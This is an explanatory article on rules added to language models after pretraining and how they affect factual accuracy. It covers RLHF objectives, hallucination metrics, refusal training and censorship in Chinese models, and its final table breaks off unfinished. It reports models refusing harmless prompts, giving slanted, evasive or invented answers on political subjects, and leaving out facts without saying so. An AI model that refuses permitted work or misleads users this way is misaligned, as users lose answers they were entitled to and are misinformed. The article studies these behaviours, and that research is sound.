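# Hidden behavioural rules added to language models after pretraining, and their effect on factual accuracy

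## What is added after pretraining, and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers build these models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and the result is a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further so that it answers questions, refuses some requests and responds in a chosen manner.

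Post-training adds behavioural constraints, which are rules or learned habits that limit what a model says or how it says it. Developers publish some of these rules and keep others private. Some of the habits are side effects of training that nobody wrote down. Any of these constraints can remove a fact from an answer, replace it with approved wording, or make a shaky claim sound certain. Whether a constraint makes a model more or less accurate depends partly on the constraint and, to a surprising degree, on how one counts errors.

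### One question, from base model to product

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), shows how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the right name, but post-training changed the text that came with it.

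A model that has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate the replies in example conversations, falls between those two. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then influences which of several possible answers the model gives, such as whether it adds the dates of a presidency, a caveat, or a friendly opening.

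An airline might run the model as a booking assistant, with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message, usually hidden from the user) that tells it to discuss only travel. The question about 2006 would then get the reply "I can only help with flights". The model could still produce the name, because a system prompt doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the airline also adds an output filter, a separate program that blocks any reply naming a politician, a user who gets the model to name one despite its instructions will see only a stock message. The filter can withhold true or false answers, but it can't correct a false one.

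Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes what a model knows. According to the well-known superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training only selects a format. If that were strictly right, a constraint could stop a model from stating a fact but could hardly change what it had learned. Lambert rejects the hypothesis, pointing out that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. That is good evidence about reasoning, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that most stored facts come from pretraining. The example of the president fits that claim, though a single prompt is weak evidence.

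### SFT, the reward model and RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to prompts for the SFT step, and trained GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining. At each position in the example reply, training raises the probability of the piece of text that the human wrote. The model learns the format of an answer, along with whatever else the examples have in common.

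Next came the reward model, a second model that scores replies as the raters would. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine replies make 36 pairs). Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the reply the rater preferred, y₂ for the other, and r for the score. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

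where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two replies score the same, the reward model in effect predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first. If the first scores two points higher, the prediction is about 88%.

In the third step, RLHF proper, the model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

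E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the replies that π writes. On its own, it would push the model towards any text that the reward model overrates. The second term limits this by penalising π for moving away from π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π shifts probability to replies that were improbable under π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single reply, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of its new probability over its old one. If a reply has become ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β, which is 2.3 points of reward at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. With a small β, even a habit that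 raters like only slightly can become much more common.

Neither term measures whether a reply is true. Training favours a true reply only if raters prefer it, and raters are fallible. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When goals conflicted during training, the team put helpfulness to the user first, and it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Even so, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, against 41% for GPT-3. RLHF has no built-in tendency to make models less accurate, because its effect depends on what raters prefer. It did lower scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team largely reversed these drops by adding a third term, weighted by a number γ, that rewards the model for predicting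 pretraining text well.

Post-training recipes have since grown. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Many developers have used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, by 2026 the developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had each merged the skills of more than ten specialist models into one model. A constraint can enter at any of these stages, so an outsider who notices a behaviour in the finished model will struggle to trace it to a single decision.

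### Where a rule sits, and what it governs

A rule in the weights, a rule in a system prompt and a filter can all produce the same sentence on the user's screen. A rule in the weights stays with the model, including in products that other companies build on it. The operator can rewrite a rule in a system prompt in minutes, and the rule no longer applies when somebody runs the same model without that prompt. A filter is separate from the model and acts on its input or output.

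Training and prompting also interact. Ouyang and colleagues put an instruction before factual questions, telling the model to reply "I have no comment" when it was unsure. The RLHF-trained models then tended to give truthful but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods. Plain GPT-3, given the same instruction, did this less well. An instruction's effect depends on how the model has been trained to respond to instructions, so a published error rate describes a model together with the prompt used to test it.

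Rules also differ in what they govern. Content rules name a subject or a kind of request and tell the model to refuse it, avoid it or present it in a set way. Style rules govern tone, length and format, whatever the subject. Lambert's illustration of format suggests that style rules can also affect factual accuracy. Asked about sleeping better, an early model replies with one sentence recommending regular bedtimes, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The modern reply is a structured plan with headings, which recommends no caffeine after lunch and five to ten minutes of morning light. The longer reply makes many more claims, any of which could be wrong. A rule that favours short answers has the opposite risk, since the model may leave out a qualification that made a claim true.

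### Four outcomes that graders mix up

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, published through OpenAI) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One of the questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is false, and it is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. "One of the Dutch forwards" is true but incomplete. "I don't know" is an abstention, because the model declines for lack of an answer. "I can't discuss named individuals" would be a refusal, because the model declines a request it treats as disallowed, whether or not it could have answered correctly.

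The difference between refusals and abstentions is very important for studying hidden rules, but the standard graders don't record it. Wei and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and "not attempted", and put both refusals and abstentions in the third class. Graders also treat incomplete answers differently. Suppose a question asks for a day, month and year, and the model gives only the right year. Wei and colleagues would count that as not attempted, because it omits part of the answer and contradicts nothing. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three labels but lists incomplete answers under incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but lack the required detail. A rule that made a model vaguer could therefore raise its measured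 error rate under one scheme but not under another, even when both grade the same outputs.

### The same change on six measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After its developer adds a constraint, the model gets 50 of the same questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40.

| Measure | How to compute it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
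| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers overall | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Errors among attempted answers | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 40% | 17% |
| Wrong answers where the model was not right | wrong ÷ (all questions − right) | 100% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 20 | 40 |
| F-score | harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right | 60% | 62.5% |

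Accuracy fell, but every other measure improved. Researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for three different rows. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which fell from 40% to 10%. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers as a share of answered questions, which fell from 40% to 17%. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get fully right, which fell from 100% to 20%.

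News reports can make error rates seem higher than they are. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) said that the model got 57% of questions right and called its hallucination rate of 86% "shockingly high". That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. A reader could easily have thought the share was 86%, more than twice as large. Subtracting the 37% wrong from the 57% right gives 20, which matches GPT-5.5's score on the right-minus-wrong index from Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test.

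The ranking of models also depends on the measure. In a September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score, 44. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) later presented Google's model as the least likely to hallucinate, citing its index score of 54, the highest on a revised version of the test. But a model can lead that index by answering more questions correctly, even if it never declines to answer the rest.

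Two OpenAI models, compared on SimpleQA in the company's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), come close to the invented example. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A scoreboard that counts only right answers would put the older model two points ahead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoreboards reward guessing and so help hallucination persist.

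Which row to trust depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a declined question and minus p for a wrong answer. In the example, the model scores 60 − 40p before the constraint and 50 − 10p after it, and the two scores are equal at p = ⅓. The constrained model is better if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers to medical questions seem to exceed that threshold easily, but wrong answers in brainstorming for a pub quiz perhaps do not. Very high penalties give absurd results, though, since at p = 9 both versions score below zero and would lose to a model that declined all 100 questions.

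It also matters which questions the model declines. If the other answers stayed as they were, the 40 declined questions in the example were 30 that the model used to get wrong and 10 that it used to get right, so the constraint removed mostly errors. If it had removed 40 questions at random, the model would on average have kept 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The error rate among attempted answers would have stayed at 40%, and wrong answers as a share of all questions would have fallen from 40% to 24% only because the model answered fewer questions. A rule that bans a subject may well behave like the random case, because it applies whether or not the model knows the answer.

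*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent the names of software packages when writing code, and refusals distorted its ranking in this way. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate of the five per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per reply (2.15%). Its per-reply rate was lowest mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal contains no invented packages.

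Abstentions can also mislead unless the test checks whether a model answers the questions it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) checked this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, some of which had no valid option. Of eight models, the one the paper calls ChatGPT Astra had the highest median accuracy (54.1%) and by far the most abstentions (68.6% of questions). It abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a valid option.

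## Refusal training and the facts it withholds

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm, such as requests for weapon-making instructions. A refusal withholds any true information the answer would have contained, which is the intent when the request is dangerous. But the same training leads models to refuse harmless questions, and some researchers suspect that it makes models less truthful even when they do answer.

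### Why refusals spread to harmless questions

A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Afterwards the two larger models gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. The models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program.

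This happens because all prompts share the same weights. A training step on one prompt adjusts the weights, and so changes the model's replies to other prompts too. Write x for a harmful prompt in the training set and x′ for some other prompt. One step of training the model to refuse x changes the probability that it refuses x′ roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

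Lu and colleagues compute K by taking the gradient of the model's output for each prompt and multiplying the two gradients together. Each gradient lists how much the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. K is large when the same weights matter for both prompts. They use only the first piece of the reply, because the opening largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high when refusal training began and stayed high throughout. The training raised the refusal rates for both kinds of prompt together and did not teach the model to tell them apart. Early on, it also made the model more likely to refuse ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms was about 10% for a time, then fell.

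If similarity is the cause, reducing it should reduce over-refusal. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding a stage before the refusal training, which they left unchanged. In the added stage, they gave the model 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, and adjusted its earlier layers until the two groups had clearly different internal representations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, the share of prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B. Both models remained about as safe on harmful prompts, losing one or two percentage points. Adding harmless look-alikes to the ordinary training examples worked less well, raising Qwen2.5-7B to 53% and leaving Llama-3-8B at 59%.

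The extra stage slightly reduced the models' knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell by one or two points in all three models, and Llama-3-8B dropped from 45% to 39% on a set of science questions. Qwen2.5-7B, however, improved on another science test. Lu and colleagues expected some loss, since nothing in their method protects stored facts. A developer who makes a model answer more harmless questions should therefore also check whether its answers are still right.

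### Refusal rates in 2026

Published over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test prompts. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the company's own harmless test requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 claims one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Refusal rates are much higher on trickier prompts. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of prompts to six models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. The table shows results on three sets of prompts that their makers had labelled harmless. XSTest is an older, handwritten set, and the other two contain trickier prompts.

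| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocks by a separate filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

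XSTest no longer distinguishes these models, but the other two sets do. Anthropic's claim about Opus 5 is consistent with the refusals the model itself writes. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked nearly three times as many prompts as the model refused, for a combined rate of 23.6%. Jordan could tell filter blocks from model refusals because the providers' software returned a different code for each.

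Jordan also found that searching for stock refusal phrases, as Lu and colleagues did, can misstate refusal rates. Across all prompts, including harmful ones, the search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

Refusal rates are especially high in biology and computer security. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, and the rate of flat refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Some prompts involved dangerous pathogens or toxins, so not every refusal was a mistake. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which suggests that a filter or a fixed template produced them. Weidener and colleagues work for a company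 that uses AI in biology, so they have a stake in the question, but they published their prompts.

The ranking of models by how often they refuse can also reverse from one subject to another. In *BioFirewall* (2026), three Claude models screened biological sequences. Haiku 4.5, which refused the most in Jordan's table, refused none of the 100 harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 37.

*GlobeBench* (2026) shows how refusals can distort a measure of ability. The benchmark tests how well models simulate environments in text, in domains such as code and games. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items and the newer Opus 5.5 refused 41%, nearly always because the provider's system flagged the content as a computer-security risk. On the items they attempted, the two models scored almost the same, at 44.2% and 44.9%. Counted over all items, those scores become roughly 16% and 26%, an apparent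 improvement that comes mostly from fewer refusals.

Some refusals seem to depend on details unrelated to danger. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

More refusals don't reliably make a model safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.2%. Within one developer's line of models, though, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can rise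 together. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks related to security, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Both findings fit the account from Lu and colleagues, in which stronger refusal training increases refusals of both kinds of prompt, but the size of the increase for harmless prompts depends on how well the model tells the two kinds apart.

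### When leaving out a fact misleads

A refusal adds no error to a model's score, but its effect on users depends on whether they can tell that something is missing. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix. If the model refuses because the question resembles a request for toxic gas, the user knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere. If the model instead warns against mixing bleach with ammonia but doesn't mention mixing bleach with acidic cleaners, the user may conclude that bleach and vinegar are safe together. An answer that leads a reasonable reader to a false belief is inaccurate, even if every statement in it is true.

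To catch this kind of error, a grader needs a list of the facts that a full answer should contain and must check whether the reply discloses any omissions. A refusal rate doesn't measure how many facts are missing or whether the reply discloses that they are.

A refusal can also mislead by implying that a harmless subject is dangerous or shameful. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message from a user who is proud to be Jewish, which Llama-3-8B refused to answer on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. The related Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.5% of those mentioning Latinos. Users who ask about these groups therefore lose more information than the model's average refusal rate suggests.

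On dangerous subjects, refusals seem to withhold usable instructions much more than general knowledge. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered the rewritten request every time in 263 of the cases. These were borderline requests, so the result may not hold for the most dangerous subjects.

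### Truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3

A more worrying possibility is that refusal training makes the answers themselves less truthful. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for a connection inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with false answers, then pushed the activity away from it by increasing amounts. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject datasets.

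| Push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards falsehood) | 10.7 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no push) | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The smallest push slightly lowered the truthfulness score. The next raised it to 1.2 points above its starting value, but also increased harmful compliance on AdvBench by 1.4 percentage points. Refusals fell sharply with stronger pushes. The strongest nearly doubled the truthfulness score, but the model then complied with about three-quarters of AdvBench's harmful requests. Two published methods for making models more truthful also increased harmful compliance in the same model, so the effect isn't limited to this direction.

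Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer fell. If the probability of the wrong answer fell more, the head had been supporting false answers. They used a similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies to identify the heads that support refusal. Some heads did both, and when the researchers interfered with these, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

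The overlap is evidence of a link, but the method may exaggerate the overlap. To find the refusal heads, the team used 157 harmful prompts on which pushing the model towards truthfulness had already stopped it from refusing. That choice favours heads that affect both behaviours. Both tests also required the model to answer with the letter A or B, so some shared heads may simply handle multiple-choice questions.

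The proposed remedy protects refusal while the model learns something else. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the heads' activity into simpler features, to isolate features tied to refusal but not to false answers. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless common-sense questions and corrected every update:

corrected update = g − Π(g)

Here g is the ordinary update and Π(g) is the part that lies along the refusal directions. Subtracting Π(g) keeps those directions fixed while allowing the rest of the model to change.

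Without the correction, even harmless training data weakened refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%, and LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, raised it to 2.9%. The correction, which also uses LoRA, brought the rate down to 0.6%, with no harmful compliance on StrongReject. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests was 75.1% with the correction and 76.4% with plain LoRA. The paper also claims a gain of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but this seems to rest on an arithmetic error. The scores in its table average about 68.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, not the stated 56.15%, so the gain is closer to 6 points.

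The remedy also raised truthfulness slightly. On a differently scored version of TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 34.8 to 36.5 with the remedy but fell to 33.2 with plain LoRA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 47.3 to 49.3 with the remedy but fell to 43.8 with plain LoRA. Truthfulness and refusal therefore don't have to trade off, at least for small gains.

### Does refusal training cause false statements?

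Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that "overly aggressive alignment can suppress a model's knowledge". The over-refusal results support this if it means that models withhold things they could have said. The steering experiment doesn't show that refusal training makes models state more falsehoods, because the team changed truthfulness and found that refusal weakened. Showing the reverse effect would require training two copies of a base model on the same data, leaving the refusal examples out of one, and comparing their answers to harmless factual questions. The paper contains no such comparison.

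Strong steering might also stop refusals simply by damaging the model's language in general. Some of the harmful replies that the paper prints begin with garbled words such as "I'm't", which suggests such damage. This wouldn't by itself explain the higher truthfulness scores, but the table includes no steering of equal strength in a random direction, which would help to separate general damage from the effect of the chosen direction.

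Other evidence counts weakly against the stronger claim. Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that mixing refusal examples into SFT typically leaves general ability intact. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has a low over-refusal rate but hallucinates factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is also more accurate overall. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is little evidence about cause, but it does show that a developer can keep over-refusal low without reducing hallucination.

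Stopping a model from refusing doesn't give it the facts. In one example, Mahmoud and colleagues contrast the ordinary model's refusal to answer a question about race and crime with a "truthful" reply full of statistics. The figures look invented, since all six crime rates have the same two digits before the decimal point. If they are, the refusal was the more accurate reply.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

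Developers argue that models should withhold some true information, such as a detailed procedure for making a biological weapon, because it could do enormous harm. The model usually can't verify whether a question comes from a researcher or an attacker. Models also have enough specialist knowledge for this to matter. Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. They also raise the main counterargument, that nobody has settled whether strict filters prevent much harm or mostly obstruct legitimate research. When a model runs one step of an automated research process, a single refusal can stop the whole process.

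OpenAI responded by changing what training rewards. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that flat refusals depend too much on how a request sounds. They gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Under the new approach, the model should judge whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. It can then answer fully, give general information without operational detail (a "safe completion"), or refuse with an explanation and alternatives.

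In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

For example, a full answer to a dangerous question might have a helpfulness score (h) of 1 and a safety score (s) of 0, and so receive no reward. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 receives a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 receives 0.6, so training favours the overview. The helpfulness score rewards offering good alternatives and being open about a refusal, but the formula has no separate term for factual accuracy.

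Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, automated graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

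These results come from the company that built the models, but the controlled comparison and the outside reviewers make them fairly strong evidence of more useful replies. They provide little evidence about accuracy. On the automated helpfulness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, a flat refusal scores 1, so almost any relevant partial answer scores higher. A partial answer can score 3 whether or not it includes a notice to the user that something is missing.

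In the fireworks example, GPT-5 openly withheld specific currents and battery types and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, so the user could tell what was missing and where to find it. OpenAI's policy also allows broad overviews of sensitive topics, such as the methods of car thieves, and a reader could easily mistake an overview for all the information the model has.

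Later work has continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make refusals more informative without changing when the model refuses. Partial answers are also common in models from companies other than OpenAI. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help on the study's riskiest biology prompts. A test that records only refusals would count such a reply as an answer, even if it left out the detail the researcher needed.

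## Subjects on which models are trained to give an approved answer

Some rules prescribe what a model should say about a subject. Users then get a fluent answer with no sign that a rule shaped it, whereas after a refusal they at least know that they have no answer. Political restrictions in Chinese models are the best-studied case, because Chinese law limits political content and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to examine.

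Suppose a user asks what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when troops crushed the protests centred on Tiananmen Square and killed many people. A model can refuse to discuss it, describe the protests but omit the killings, give a slanted account in which the government restored order and the country prospered, or state a falsehood, such as that nobody died. The omission and the slanted account could also leave the user believing that nobody died.

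An approved answer harms accuracy most when it presents a checkable fact as an opinion or an opinion as a fact. Whether troops killed civilians is a checkable fact. The number of dead is also a factual question, though historians have only estimates. Whether one-party rule has been good for China is partly a question of values, so a developer may reasonably want the model to set out several views.

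### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes how the state enforces this. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Regulators then audit how models answer politically sensitive questions, and can fine a company or shut it down. The measures exempt services that aren't offered to the public in China, but a company that sells the same model everywhere may carry the restrictions abroad.

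A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives more detail. It took effect that November. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that it lists 31 security risks and is a recommendation, not a binding law. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. Neither threshold measures whether the answers are true. If this secondary source is right, companies have a reason to answer borderline questions in approved wording, because too many refusals would also fail the test.

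### Refusals and false answers in nine models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English.

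In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in short replies. Jordan found that this method can misstate refusal rates, but Pan and Xu report over 90% agreement with other ways of judging, and the gap between the two groups is too large for this error to explain.

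The difference in false answers is less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's rate may understate how often its answers were inaccurate, because it refused so often. If the rate is a share of all its replies, including refusals, about 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

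These inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. One Chinese model, for example, replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model said that the government manages the internet lawfully, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. The rest were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A rule blocking the true answer could have caused this, but so could ignorance, and Pan and Xu accept that their measure includes both.

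The restrictions can also affect questions that have little to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### The same request about different countries

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals of political requests depend on the country involved or reflect general caution. They asked models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions of each request. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for instance, gave a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user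 to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The four American models also refused requests set in China more often, rejecting 22.9% of them and almost none of the others. A restriction tied to China therefore appears in models from both countries, though it is much stronger in the Chinese ones.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. When the aim of organising was to support the government, they still refused 53.7% of requests. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The requests in the experiment were for help rather than facts, so the results show where the restriction applies but do not measure how many false statements it causes.

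The restriction also takes a different form in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 percentage points, while the share of evasive answers, such as suggestions to use official channels, rose from 2% to 23%. These evasions account for only part of the change, but they are not counted as refusals.

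Models from other countries also refuse more in some languages than in others. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian. However, some replies that it counted as refusals said only that the model didn't know the person, which would make them abstentions.

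### Slanted answers in place of refusals

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined the content of small open-weight models' replies when they do answer. A human reader labelled 32 Chinese-language replies from each of four models, on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. A reply could have more than one label.

| Model and developer | Accurate | Wrong facts | Propaganda framing | Evasive | Refused |
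|---|---|---|---|---|---|
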